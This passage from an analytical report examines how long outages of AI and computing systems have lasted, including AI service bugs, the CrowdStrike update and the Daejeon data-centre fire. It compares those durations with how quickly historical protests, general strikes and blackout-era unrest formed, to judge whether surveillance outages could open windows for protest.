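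The Claude bugs were mild, though. The first of the two 2025 bugs affected only a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4. A camera network that missed a few more faces for a month would still identify most people. A silent failure would have to be severe to help protesters much, but the police are more likely to notice a severe failure.

### Repairs by hand and burned hardware

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. Many of them crashed and could not start normally, so technicians had to repair them one at a time even after CrowdStrike withdrew the update. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that customers restored many systems within hours and that about 99 percent of the computers were online again by the evening of July 29. The share online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to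 week, so recovery was practically complete after ten days.

A regime that ran AI on thousands of separate cameras or police terminals could face the same kind of repair, though it could start with the ones it needed most.

A fire in South Korea did far more lasting damage. On the evening of September 26, 2025, lithium batteries caught fire at the Daejeon site of the National Information Resources Service, which runs computer systems for ministries and local governments. Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, reports that the fire destroyed 96 systems and that operators shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat. The emergency call system was among those that went offline. No other site had a live copy of these systems that could take over immediately. The government had finished building a backup center in Gongju in May 2023 but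 never paid to equip it fully.

Three days after the fire, 73 of the 647 systems (11 percent) were working again, including 20 of the 36 that the government ranked as most important. By day 21 the government had raised its count of affected systems to 709, and 357 of them were running. The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* reports that 77.5 percent of the top grade had returned, 60.3 percent of the second, 55.9 percent of the third and 40.9 percent of the fourth. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that the government announced on day 95 that all the systems were back.

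Fire damage explains only part of the delay. On day 21, 352 systems were still down, and if the early count of 96 destroyed systems was right, at least 256 of them had not burned.

The operators also misjudged how long they would need. Two days after the fire, the interior ministry said restoration would take at least two weeks. A day later, it estimated up to a month for the destroyed systems and one to two weeks for the rest. By mid-October, it aimed to restore most of the remaining systems by November 20, and the last three returned on December 29. A regime might be just as wrong about when it would regain control.

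Some of the data was never recovered because officials had kept work files on G-Drive, a cloud drive with no backup. Police who lost a watchlist or a database of faces this way would have to rebuild it from other records. Until they did, even working software would have no records to match faces against.

### Models that have to be replaced

A regime can also lose the use of a model that still works. A foreign supplier might cut off access, or the rulers might stop trusting the model after finding that someone had tampered with it. In 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, although the models still worked. The agencies needed substitutes, and technical repairs could not have shortened the wait.

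Switching to another AI model can be almost immediate if somebody has prepared for it. Ticong points out that without preparation, software tied to one company's model cannot switch by itself, and staff may have to request access, rebuild instructions or wait for engineers to change the connections.

Even a planned change to a newer model from the same company takes work. Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before releasing it, and the harmful instruction about shorter answers came out of that work. A police force that had to change suppliers without warning would probably need weeks too, though this is a guess from one company's practice. New face-recognition software would add to the delay, because different systems usually encode faces differently and the police would have to reprocess all their stored photographs.

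### The durations side by side

| Cause | Case | First useful service | Full restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Claude, June 16, 2026 | 37 minutes for most models | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Software fault | Claude, June 23, 2026 | Not reported | 85 minutes |
| Computing center outage | Grok, September 3, 2026 | Not reported | 3 hours 37 minutes |
| Mostly single-endpoint faults | Microsoft, April and May 2025 | Not reported | A quarter took over 32 hours (April) or 49 hours (May) to mitigate |
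| Silent fault | Claude, August to September 2025 | Service never stopped | 10 and 30 days |
| Silent fault | Claude Code, March to April 2026 | Service never stopped | 4 and 15 days |
| Repair machine by machine | CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Hours for many systems | About 10 days |
| Destroyed data center | Daejeon, September 2025 | 3 days for 20 of 36 top-grade services | 95 days |
| Withdrawn model | No measured case | Minutes if a substitute is ready | Probably weeks if not |

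### Why a regime's systems might return sooner or later

A regime that feared an uprising would repair its police systems first. Priority can help a lot. In Daejeon, top-grade services were about five times as likely as services in general to be restored in the first three days. The regime may also have spare capacity. Chinese police bureaus that run their own copies of the same model could send work to each other while engineers repaired a broken copy, if their networks allowed it.

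It can also make do with poor service. A commercial provider wants almost every request to succeed before it declares an outage over, but police looking for the leaders of a march could use a system that failed a third of the time. (What they could do with no AI at all is a matter for a later section.)

Secrecy can slow repairs. Chen and colleagues found that engineers resolved incidents faster when they had a written troubleshooting guide, but a security service may keep such documents from most of its technicians. It may also refuse to let an outside supplier examine the system. If only a few specialists understand the software, they will have to choose what to repair first when several systems fail together. Most of the AI cases above involve one company repairing its own service. In Daejeon, hundreds of systems stopped at once and recovery was the slowest, although the fire makes it impossible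 to say how much of the delay was due to the number of systems involved.

Replacing hardware could delay a regime for longer. South Korea needed three months even though it had another government site, in Daegu, where it could rebuild the burned systems. A country that cannot buy advanced AI chips because of export controls would have to take them from its own companies and universities. A dictatorship can order that quickly, but moving the machines and installing the software would take time.

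As far as anyone has shown, all of these outages were accidents or mistakes. After a deliberate attack, engineers would have to make sure the attacker was gone before trusting the systems again, and the attacker might return while they were checking.

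## How fast protests and general strikes have formed

In December 2024, several thousand South Koreans gathered outside their parliament about ninety minutes after their president declared martial law. Iran's revolution of 1978–79 took thirteen months. Cases this far apart are easier to compare if each is split into three intervals:

- from the trigger to the first large crowd, meaning several thousand people in one place or, for a strike, stoppages across several cities or industries
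- from that crowd to one that police could not contain, meaning that they stopped trying to block or clear it
- from the trigger to the outcome, meaning that the ruler left or reversed the decision people were protesting against

The middle interval most closely matches growth time in the timing condition, although police may still later arrest people from a crowd they could not clear.

### Seoul, December 2024

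President Yoon Suk-yeol went on television at 10:23 p.m. on December 3 and declared martial law. By about 11 p.m. police were blocking the gates of the National Assembly. New Lines Magazine's *How Memories of Struggle Spurred the Defense of South Korea’s Democracy* describes a veteran activist who arrived around midnight and found more than a thousand people there. The Asia Business Daily's *This Is Not a Mere Incident but a Grave Situation* cites unofficial police estimates of about 4,000 by midnight. Both numbers are small for a city of more than nine million.

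Police could still handle a crowd of this size. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) describes protesters surrounding an armored vehicle and refusing to let it pass until police cleared them away. But the crowd delayed police and soldiers while lawmakers climbed fences to get inside. At about 1 a.m. the lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and troops began leaving within minutes. Yoon's cabinet lifted the decree at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after he had announced it.

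An outage of a regime's AI systems would lack most of the conditions that let South Koreans mobilize so quickly against martial law. The president announced the emergency on television himself, so opponents learned of it immediately and knew that everyone else had too. They also knew to go to parliament, because it can cancel martial law by majority vote and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his drive there and asked people to come and help.

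*How South Korea's Democracy Saved Itself* (Draudt-Véjares, 2024) traces the response to the December 2024 martial law declaration back to networks of unions, students and parties that formed under the dictatorship of the 1980s. Protests against an earlier president in 2016 had drawn millions. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, which has 1.2 million members, called for a general strike within hours of the declaration.

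The soldiers' reluctance may have mattered more than the crowd. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that military self-restraint was seemingly the only thing that stopped Yoon. The troops reportedly learned their destination only moments before boarding their helicopters, and none had a proper briefing (Waging Nonviolence, 2025). We can therefore infer little from Seoul about how a crowd would fare against a force willing to shoot, though it is good evidence of how fast people can gather.

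Removing Yoon took much longer. *Let them speak out* (Jung and Lee, 2026) describes near-daily mass rallies over the next 122 days, until the Constitutional Court upheld his impeachment.

### Kathmandu, September 2025

Nepal's government banned 26 social media platforms on September 4, 2025. Many young people were already angry. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The 2025 Gen Z Uprising in Nepal*, posts tagged #NepoBaby had for months contrasted the luxury of politicians' families with the corruption and unemployment everyone else faced. Human Rights Watch's *Nepal* (2025) dates the protest organizing to September 5–7, especially on Discord, a chat platform that was banned but still reachable through virtual private networks. Protest servers there quickly gained tens of thousands of members.

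Thousands of people began to gather at Kathmandu's usual protest site at about 9 a.m. on September 8, 2025, with official permission. At about 11:30, protesters pulled down the barricade on the main road to parliament. Police opened fire an hour later and killed 17 people in the city that day. On September 9, many people protested the killings, and some groups burned government buildings. Crowds overran all but a few of the city's police stations, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned that afternoon.

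The barricade fell two and a half hours after people began to gather, but the police lost control of the city only after about a day. By then the shootings had given people a second, stronger reason to come.

Of the cases here, Nepal also comes closest to showing how a protest forms when monitoring fails. News On AIR's *Karki Inquiry Commission Report Highlights Intelligence Agency’s Failure in Gen Z Movement* reports that an official inquiry found the intelligence service had expected only 3,000 to 5,000 people, which led other agencies to scale down their deployment. The service's chief told the inquiry that it lacked the technology and skilled staff to follow protest organizing on TikTok, X and YouTube. Software that read those posts might well have produced a better estimate, because the organizers made little effort to hide.

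But an intelligence chief facing an inquiry has an obvious motive to blame the equipment. The same inquiry found that the army had prior information that the protest could escalate dangerously, according to *Leaked Gen Z revolt probe report holds Oli, Lekhak liable to prosecution* (Poudel, 2026). Part of the state had therefore seen the danger, but the police were still unprepared.

The inquiry's standing is also in question, because Nepal's National Human Rights Commission has called for an investigation of the inquiry's chair, as Sharma (2026) reports in *Nepal’s Gen-Z Protest and Violence*. The commission also concluded that the violence on the second day, September 9, was coordinated and organized, according to Nepali Times' *NHRC report delves into 9 september riots*. If that is right, organized groups account for part of that day's speed, which makes it weaker evidence of how fast a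 cascade can spread among strangers.

### Leipzig and Tunis

The East German demonstrations that Lohmann studied grew out of prayers for peace held at St. Nicholas Church in Leipzig since 1982. The year 1989 was different because activists had watched the count in the May 7 local elections and found signs of fraud, and because Hungary had begun to remove its border fence, which gave East Germans a way out to the West.

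About a thousand people joined the first Monday demonstration on September 4. Between 5,000 and 8,000 marched on September 25, and about 70,000 on October 9. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready that evening, but they let the march pass. From September 25 to October 9, the crowd doubled about every four days, slower than any of the invented rates in the section on models.

The party leader, Erich Honecker, lost power on October 18, and the Berlin Wall opened on November 9, 66 days after the first demonstration. The interval would be six months if counted from the fraudulent election instead.

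Tunisia's revolt began on December 17, 2010, when Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor in the town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests broke out locally almost at once, but for weeks they stayed mostly in the country's poor interior. About 5,000 people followed Bouazizi's coffin on January 5. Police killings in two other inland towns between January 8 and 10 helped spread the revolt to the coast and the capital. On January 12 a union strike brought tens of thousands into the streets of Sfax, the second-largest city, and the army moved into Tunis. President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled on January 14, 28 days after the revolt began.

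Tunisians could build on the national trade union federation and an earlier revolt. The federation had branches in almost every town, and some of them sided with the protesters long before the national leadership did. The earlier revolt, in the Gafsa mining region in 2008, lasted nearly six months, though Ben Ali's police contained it.

Fear of the police explains only part of these delays. In Italy, where protest is legal, a movement against rising living costs opened its Instagram page on October 4, 2026, and thousands marched in several cities on October 17, according to *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (2026). Gathering strangers took 13 days even without the threat of prison, although the organizers chose the date and might have managed an earlier one. The movement's chat network, which had filled its WhatsApp community and expanded to Telegram, split after the marches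 into a more radical branch and a more moderate one. The Korean unions and parties, which had decades of practice, helped sustain four months of rallies.

### How a strike differs from a march

People can join a strike by staying home, while marchers have to gather where cameras can record them. On the first day, a striker can pass as ill. Police also cannot use tear gas on a million people spread across their own homes.

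Employers can identify all absent workers from an attendance list without using AI, so an outage of face-recognition cameras would protect marchers much more than strikers.

People also give up more to strike than to march. A march may take an afternoon, while a striker loses wages every day and may lose the job. Workers want to know in advance that their colleagues will stay out too, but they can't judge this by looking at a crowd. Broad strikes therefore usually depend on existing unions, professional associations or religious networks to tell them.

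A strike can prolong an outage, mainly by keeping home the technicians, network engineers and power-station staff needed to restore the AI systems. The length of the delay depends on the fault. One engineer can roll back a bad software update, but the machine-by-machine repairs after the CrowdStrike update would have taken far longer if the technicians had been on strike. A regime can reduce this risk by keeping a small, well-paid repair crew on site. Most software faults also end within hours, before a strike call could take effect.

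### Three general strikes

Early on Saturday, March 13, 1920, a naval brigade marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. The elected government fled, and the unions called a general strike the same day. By Monday it had spread across most of Germany, and some 12 million people eventually took part. Berlin lost its trams, electricity and newspapers. Many civil servants refused to take Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up on March 17.

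The strike against Kapp worked about as fast as a national strike can, and it had unusual advantages. The unions had millions of members, and leading members of the elected government had backed the call, so workers had good reason to expect that others would join. Kapp never controlled most of the state he claimed to run. In the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the strike turned into an armed uprising of at least 50,000 workers, which the restored government's troops defeated within weeks.

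In Iran, strikes spread widely only in the fall of 1978, about nine months after police shot protesters in the city of Qom on January 9. Those protests began within two days of a newspaper article insulting Ayatollah Khomeini. Mosques and bazaar merchants already formed a national network, and mourning ceremonies forty days after each round of killings gave people a known date for the next protest. When oil workers walked out in late October, production fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million within days.

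The Shah appointed a military government on November 6. Troops forced many oil workers back to work, but the strike resumed in December. The military government at first banned marches for the religious holidays of Tasua and Ashura, then allowed them, and millions marched on December 10 and 11. The Shah left Iran on January 16, 1979, and what remained of his government fell on February 11.

Striking power workers are often said to have cut the electricity each evening in these months during the state television news. This is plausible, because power workers did join the strikes, blackouts were common by December, and the army had taken over state broadcasting. But the evening news also falls when people use the most electricity, and the oil strike had left fuel short, so an overloaded grid would have failed at about the same time each night without any political intent. Strike committees'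 orders, or utility logs showing cuts that began and ended with the broadcast, would be much better evidence than viewers' memories. Even if the story is true, it shows only that workers inside a system can choose when it fails, not that the missed broadcasts sped up the revolution.

Myanmar's strike formed almost as fast as Germany's but failed to remove the army from power. The generals seized power on February 1, 2021. Doctors and nurses at dozens of hospitals stopped work on February 3, and teachers, bank staff and railway workers followed. Tens of thousands marched in Yangon, the largest city, on February 7, and a general strike on February 22 closed businesses across the country. The protesters could draw on memories of uprisings in 1988 and 2007 and on a party that had won a landslide election three months before the coup.

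The army responded with gunfire, killing more than 100 people on March 27 alone. It also used what it knew about strikers as state employees to punish them. Security forces drove railway workers out of their state housing, and by May the authorities had suspended about 125,000 teachers, according to the teachers' federation. Civil war followed, with the generals still in control of the capital. Kapp had needed the civil service and the banks to govern, but Myanmar's army had its own companies and supplies and could wait while the strikers ran out of money.

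### What the campaign datasets show

The best-known systematic list of such movements is NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes), which the political scientist Erica Chenoweth began in the 2000s. It covers campaigns in which at least 1,000 people tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan analyzed 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. The nonviolent campaigns lasted about three years on average.

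In a 2020 update, which runs through 2019, Chenoweth found that about 51 percent of nonviolent campaigns had still succeeded over the whole period, but fewer than 34 percent had since 2010. Average peak participation had also fallen, from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent in the 2010s. Chenoweth listed several likely reasons, including smarter repression, dependence on digital organizing that governments can watch, and a preference for street demonstrations over strikes.

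The three-year average includes long campaigns that went quiet for months at a time, so it does not mean that filling a square takes three years. NAVCO's basic version also records only the years in which a campaign began and ended, so Nepal's five days look the same in it as a struggle that ran from January to November. The Mass Mobilization dataset, by David Clark and Patrick Regan, is more precise, with start and end dates for protests of 50 or more people since 1990. But those dates show how long a protest lasted, not how fast the movement grew, and neither dataset measures the middle interval.

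### Why the famous cases mislead

Historians write about the Leipzig crowd of September 25 because it grew into the crowd of October 9. Most crowds of that size never grow. In March 2025, less than six months before Oli fell, thousands of monarchists demonstrated close to parliament in Kathmandu. Two people died, police made more than 110 arrests, and the protest ended after the authorities imposed a curfew. A table of fast revolutions would leave this protest out, although its first crowd was comparable to that of the protest before Oli's fall, in the same city and under the same prime minister.

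How fast a strike starts is also a poor predictor of its result. A strike against the First World War spread quickly across Germany in January 1918 but collapsed within about a week. In October 1920, most of Romania's roughly 400,000 industrial workers quickly walked out, but the army broke the strike in eight days.

Some attempts at protest leave almost no record. Police stopped the 2011 march in Zimbabwe before it began, so there is no crowd whose formation can be dated. NAVCO's threshold of 1,000 participants excludes movements that never grew beyond a few hundred people. None of the protests that Freedom House counted in China in 2025 grew into a national movement.

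This selection makes growth look more likely and faster than it is. Police have more time to find the organizers of a movement that grows slowly, so slow movements are missing from the record more often. The regimes' controls were still working, which slowed protest and biases the record the other way. Nobody has measured either bias, so there is no good reason to assume that they cancel out.

### The range for each interval

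| Case | Already in place | Trigger to first large crowd or broad strike | From there to a crowd police could not contain | Trigger to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 | Unions, parties, protests of 2016 | About 90 minutes | Never tested | 6 hours (decree lifted); 122 days (president removed) |
| Nepal, 2025 | Months of online anger | 4 days | About 1 day | 5 days |
| East Germany, 1989 | Church meetings, anger at election fraud | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks (Honecker); 9 weeks (Berlin Wall) |
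| Tunisia, 2010–11 | Union branches, revolt of 2008 | 19 days | About 1 week | 28 days |
| Germany, 1920 (strike) | Unions with millions of members | 2 days | No comparable moment | 4 days |
| Iran, 1978–79 (strikes) | Mosques, bazaar merchants | About 9 months | About 2 months | 12 to 13 months |
| Myanmar, 2021 (strike and marches) | Earlier uprisings, a popular elected party | 2 to 6 days | Never happened | Army kept power |

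In the street protests, the first large crowd took between ninety minutes and three weeks to form. The ninety-minute case depended on a president announcing the trigger on live television. Where people had to organize around a fresh grievance, four days to three weeks is more realistic. Broad strikes took two days to form where unions or angry professionals were ready, and nine months in Iran.

In Nepal, Tunisia and East Germany, a large crowd grew into one that police could not contain in between one day and two weeks. In Iran, this took about two months. This range is the least certain of the three, because the crowds that police "could not contain" were often ones that the authorities chose not to shoot at. The East German government did not shoot at the 70,000 people in Leipzig, whereas Myanmar's army shot at crowds that were at least as large.

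Outcomes took from four days to thirteen months, excluding Seoul, where a decree was reversed in six hours but the president stayed in office. Egypt's took eighteen days in 2011. Kapp fell in four days, but his is also a special case because he had barely begun to govern. The fastest fall of an established government among these cases was in Nepal, where protesters took five days against a police force that had prepared for a few thousand people.

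An outage would have to last long enough for protesters to gather and become too numerous for returning police to clear. That took about five days in Nepal, counting from the ban, and about five weeks in Leipzig. The outage could end before the government fell. East Germany's rulers effectively lost control of the streets on October 9, a month before the Wall opened.

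## What power blackouts show

When a city loses power, almost everyone notices within seconds and can see from the dark windows across the street that the neighbors have noticed too. A blackout therefore brings two terms of the timing condition, detection lag and time to common knowledge, close to zero, leaving only the time people need to gather and grow in number. Blackouts can also shut down cameras and phone networks, which hampers both the police and their opponents.

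### Three blackouts in New York

Faults that spread through the grid blacked out most or all of New York City in 1965, 1977 and 2003, but only the 1977 blackout led to mass looting.

| | November 9, 1965 | July 13, 1977 | August 14, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power failed | About 5:30 p.m. | About 9:35 p.m. | About 4:10 p.m. |
| Longest outage in the city | About 13 hours | About 25 hours | About 29 hours |
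| Weather | Cool, full moon | Heat wave | Hot |
| Disorder | A handful of lootings | More than 1,600 shops looted or damaged, 1,000 fires, 3,700 arrests | Fewer arrests than on a normal August day |

It was hot during both the 1977 and 2003 blackouts, so heat alone doesn't explain the looting in 1977, though people often blame it. Unemployment explains less than one might expect, since it was about 10 percent in 1977 and about 8 percent in 2003. The city had laid off thousands of police officers in its 1975 fiscal crisis, which left about 25,000, compared with some 37,000 in 2003. But the force was not much larger in 1965 than in 1977.

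Mass looting may have been possible in 1977, and not in 1965 or 2003, because of the hour at which the power failed. In 1965 and 2003 shops were still open, so owners could lock up and stand guard, but in 1977 most had gone home. The hour was the same across the city, though, and the 1977 looting was worst in poor neighborhoods such as Bushwick in Brooklyn and the South Bronx, so local conditions may have determined where it happened.

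*Blackout Looting!* (1979), Robert Curvin and Bruce Porter's study of the 1977 arrests, describes three waves of looters. Experienced criminals began within minutes, teenagers followed, and neighbors who would not normally have stolen anything joined last. This looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, in which people with the lowest thresholds act first, and it took only a few hours.

Looting is easier to start than protest, however, because a looter can gain by acting alone, while a lone protester gains nothing and may go to prison. The time looting took to start in the 1977 blackout is therefore best read as a lower limit on how long crowds need to react when everyone sees the same opportunity at once.

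The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, caused almost no disorder. Some 60 million people live in the two countries, and many had no power until late that night or early the next morning. Phone service deteriorated as backup batteries ran down. Spain put about 30,000 police officers on duty, but people mostly walked home, directed traffic and sat outside bars. Both countries allow protest, so people didn't need to wait for police cameras to fail before protesting. The blackout shows that a sudden shared failure does not create unrest by itself, but it shows very little about what people who fear their government would do.

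### Venezuela's week without power

Venezuela in March 2019 had the grievance that Iberia lacked. Juan Guaidó, the speaker of the opposition-led legislature, had sworn himself in as interim president in January, and many governments recognized him instead of Nicolás Maduro. On March 7 the power failed in all 23 states. It stayed off for more than five days in most of the country, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Blackouts in Venezuela*.

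The regime's opponents lost phone service as well. *Venezuela's Man-Made Power Outage* (2019), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites measurements by the monitoring group NetBlocks showing that 96 percent of the country's telecommunications were offline on the third day and that connectivity was back to only 63 percent after 119 hours. Guaidó addressed a rally in Caracas on March 9, but he had called it before the blackout began.

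In *Autocrats in crisis mode*, Morales-Arilla (2025) measured how the blackout affected protest outside the capital. He used satellite images to measure each area's exposure, meaning how much its lights dimmed between March 7 and 12 compared with the five days before. He measured loyalty to the regime by the 2012 vote for Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor. His weekly protest counts for each municipality came from a Venezuelan monitoring group and covered September 2018 to July 2019.

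His method, difference-in-differences, compares how much protest changed in places the blackout hit badly with how much it changed in places it hit less. This cancels out lasting differences between municipalities and anything that affected the whole country in a given week. On average, one standard deviation more exposure (a typical gap between municipalities) was associated with 0.30 more protests a week. Protests about power and water rose by 0.22 and political protests by 0.30. Some protests seem to have counted as both.

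The effects behind these averages differ greatly with support for Chávez. The table uses the paper's coefficients to calculate the effect of one standard deviation more exposure at three levels of that support.

| Local support for Chávez | Protests per week | Chance of being spared later power rationing | Deaths from repression per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | +1.00 | −7.7 points | +0.21 |
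| Average | +0.15 | −4.3 points | +0.02 |
| One standard deviation above average | −0.70 | −0.8 points | −0.17 |

Protest rose only in badly hit areas that leaned toward the opposition. The drop in protest in loyal areas may result partly from fitting a straight line to the data. The difference between opposition and loyal areas is significant only at the 10 percent level for protest, but at the stricter 1 percent level for rationing and deaths.

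The third column refers to a schedule of planned power cuts that the government published on March 30. Caracas was exempt. Elsewhere, areas hit harder by the blackout were more likely to be on the schedule, as one would expect if their lines were in worse shape. But this link almost vanished in loyal areas. The comparison accounts for each area's position on the grid, so engineering alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. Morales-Arilla also checked whether the government was using the cuts to take opponents' phones offline. If so, the pattern should have been strongest where 4G coverage was good, and it was not.

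He argues that Maduro placated his supporters because they were easier to satisfy. They wanted only their electricity back, whereas opponents would still have had political reasons to protest after power returned. In a deep enough crisis, a ruler who cannot satisfy both groups will protect supporters and use force against everyone else to keep the two groups from protesting together.

The extra protest in badly hit opposition areas came four to nine weeks after the blackout began, not during it. By then rationing had started, phones were working again, and Guaidó was building up to an attempted military uprising on April 30. Morales-Arilla gives most weight to the rationing, though any of the three could have contributed.

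The method would also miss a rise in protest that happened everywhere at once. Such a rise may have happened, because the first version of the paper, Morales-Arilla's *Autocrats in crisis mode* (2021), describes a national shift in March toward protests about utilities, with political protests picking up again in April. Caracas Chronicles' *Protesting in Dismay* (2019), published on April 1, also describes protests and repression as the rationing began. Even so, Maduro stayed in power after a five-day blackout during a fight over the presidency. The April uprising failed because most of the army stayed loyal, and protest then declined.

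### Cuba's repeated collapses

Cuba's grid failed so often in 2026 that the country comes close to a repeated experiment. On September 18, 14ymedio's *Nuevo apagón total en Cuba por el colapso del sistema eléctrico* (2026) counted eight collapses of the entire national grid since January, on March 16 and 21, July 6, 10 and 14, August 2 and 3, and September 18. The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026) gave the same count in mid-October.

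Other news counts differ, mostly because they start at different dates. CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026) called the September failure "at least" the sixth since the US cut off fuel to the island in January. Castillo's *Cuba Faces Another Nationwide Power Outage as Energy System Crumbles* (2026) counted the July 14 collapse as the fifth of the year and the tenth in about two years, while Diario de Cuba's *Cuba sufre el tercer colapso de su sistema eléctrico en ocho días* (2026) counted it as the eleventh since 2022. None of these totals includes partial failures, such as one on August 27 that cut power to the east of the island.

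The best-documented collapse, in Cuba, began at 12:17 p.m. on Monday, July 6. Ten hours later, the grid was recovering only slowly, according to ABC Color's *Cuba se recupera lentamente de un nuevo apagón nacional* (2026). Engineers had reconnected it by early Wednesday, after roughly a day and a half, but some people still had no power. That morning, the power stations could supply about 1,000 megawatts against a demand of 2,750. Some places in Matanzas province had been dark for more than 87 hours, so their outage had begun before the national collapse.

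People started protesting about a day into the July collapse. Marquez (2026), in *Protests Erupt in La Hata, Guanabacoa as Residents Rally Against Power Outage*, describes neighbors on the edge of Havana, including residents of military housing, banging pots after nearly 24 hours without power. The report rests on an audio clip that an activist shared, but if it is right, the blackout had reached people whom the government would normally want to protect. Scattered protests broke out across the city that evening, according to CNA's *Protests break out in Havana as Cuba struggles to restore electricity* (2026).

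The August collapses followed a similar course. The grid failed at 10:43 p.m. on August 2 and again the next day while engineers were still restoring it. On the night of August 4, nearly two days after the first failure, people in Old Havana banged pots and shouted "Freedom!" Pena (2026) reports in *Protests Erupt Across Cuba Amidst Widespread Blackouts* that police arrived in force and made numerous arrests. Officers could still find a noisy crowd despite the loss of the national grid.

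Cuba's national grid collapses may not have caused the protests that followed one or two days later, because Cubans were already protesting almost constantly. *Residents Demand Freedom Amid Power Outages with Protests in Central Havana* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites the Cuban Conflict Observatory's count of 107 street protests in June, 82 of them in Havana. That was the highest monthly figure the Observatory had documented, and the grid did not collapse that month. At more than three protests a day, some would have followed any date. Daily counts from before and after each collapse would show whether the collapses led to more protests.

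Local outages seem to have been enough to start protests. One June protest in western Havana came after a single neighborhood had gone 36 hours without power (Cruz 2026, *Protests Erupt in Havana Neighborhood After Prolonged Blackout*).

The June count also gives a rough idea of how rarely a small protest turns into a large one, assuming that the protests were independent of each other. If each of the 107 Cuban protests had a 3 percent chance of setting off a national uprising, there was only about a 4 percent chance that none would. None did, so the true chance for each protest was probably below 3 percent.

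Memories of the last national uprising may be part of the reason. On July 11, 2021, a protest in San Antonio de los Baños, partly about power cuts, spread to dozens of other places the same day. Courts later sent hundreds of participants to prison. During the 2026 blackouts, Cubans knew that the state could identify protesters after the power came back.

### Giving the power back

A government that controls the power supply can also end a protest by meeting the protesters' immediate demands. In March 2024, hundreds of people in Santiago de Cuba demanded electricity and food. Residents said power returned and truckloads of rice arrived later the same day.

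Something similar may have happened in Central Havana on the night of July 7, 2026. Dozens of people were protesting outside a theater when the lights came on. They chanted "We want freedom, not electricity" for several more minutes and then went home. Rodriguez reports that residents and activists regard restoring power as a common tactic for calming protests. That night is weak evidence for it, though, because engineers were reconnecting the whole national grid and might have restored the district's power anyway.

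That the crowd stayed a few minutes after the power returned is also weak evidence. It shows that some people wanted more than electricity, but the protest still ended soon afterward. Restoring service to one district also takes less power than restoring it to a city, so a government with little to spare can send it wherever protests are loudest. Maduro's rationing protected loyal areas for a month, whereas the Cuban tactic, if it is one, would reward people for protesting, which could encourage people on other streets to protest too.

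Cuba's government was still in place in early December, after eight national grid collapses. On December 1, people in Palma Soriano, near Santiago, gathered outside the municipal government to demand electricity, according to *Power Outage Sparks Protest Outside Municipal Government in Palma Soriano* (Navarro, 2026).

### Madagascar, where the army changed sides

Power cuts helped bring down the president of Madagascar. In 2025 many people in the capital, Antananarivo, had no electricity for half the day or longer, and taps often ran dry. Young organizers who had watched the uprising in Nepal used social media to call a protest for September 25. The authorities banned it, and police used tear gas and rubber bullets on the people who came. The United Nations counted at least 22 deaths in the first few days, a number the government disputed.

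President Andry Rajoelina dismissed the cabinet on September 29, but the protesters now wanted him out as well. For two weeks police kept dispersing crowds of hundreds or thousands. On October 11, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit that manages personnel and supplies, urged other troops to refuse orders to shoot. They escorted protesters into the central square, which police had kept closed to them. The next day CAPSAT claimed command of the armed forces and installed its own choice as army chief.

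President Rajoelina fled abroad. On October 14 the National Assembly voted to remove him, and Michael Randrianirina, a CAPSAT colonel, announced that the military was taking power. He took the oath as president three days later.

The mutiny came 16 days after the first protest and the president's removal after 19, between Nepal's five days and Tunisia's 28. However, the army removed the president after the crowds had failed to do so on their own, and CAPSAT had experience from 2009, when it helped bring Rajoelina to power in a mutiny. Without the soldiers, the outcome in Madagascar might have been much like Venezuela's.

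The 16-day figure also does not show how long an outage protesters needed, because it is counted from a date that organizers chose. Antananarivo's power cuts were a long-running problem with no clear start, and the police were working throughout.

### How an AI outage would differ

Morales-Arilla's model makes one difference easy to see. A group that protests alone gains

**Z − A + T − κ**

where Z is its economic loss, A is whatever the regime gives it in compensation, T is its political grievance and κ (kappa) is the repression it faces. If another group protests too, each faces only κ/2. People protest when the total is above zero. Supporters of the regime have no political grievance, so their T is zero.

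A blackout raises Z for everyone, so in this model it can mobilize both opponents and supporters of the regime. An AI outage by itself would instead lower κ and leave Z almost unchanged. Opponents would protest once κ fell below T, but supporters who had lost nothing would stay home however weak the police became, because their total could never rise above zero. Kuran's work suggests an important exception, since some apparent supporters secretly oppose the regime.

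The delays in Cuba would not carry over directly to AI outages either. People there came out after a day or so, probably partly because it took time for food to spoil and for them to lose patience. Losing face recognition causes no such hardship, so a longer AI outage would give people more time to learn of the lapse and organize, but would not push them into the street the way a longer blackout does.

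People would find it easier to organize during an AI outage than Venezuelans did during the March 2019 blackout, because their phones would still work (the next section covers deliberate cuts to communications). But the police could also spend the whole night patrolling, whereas in a blackout they have to direct traffic, guard shops and help people out of elevators.

We cannot tell from these blackouts how many people came out because they thought the cameras were off, since the loss of surveillance coincided with darkness, heat and anger about the outages. Police strikes, which a later section covers, come closer to removing enforcement alone.

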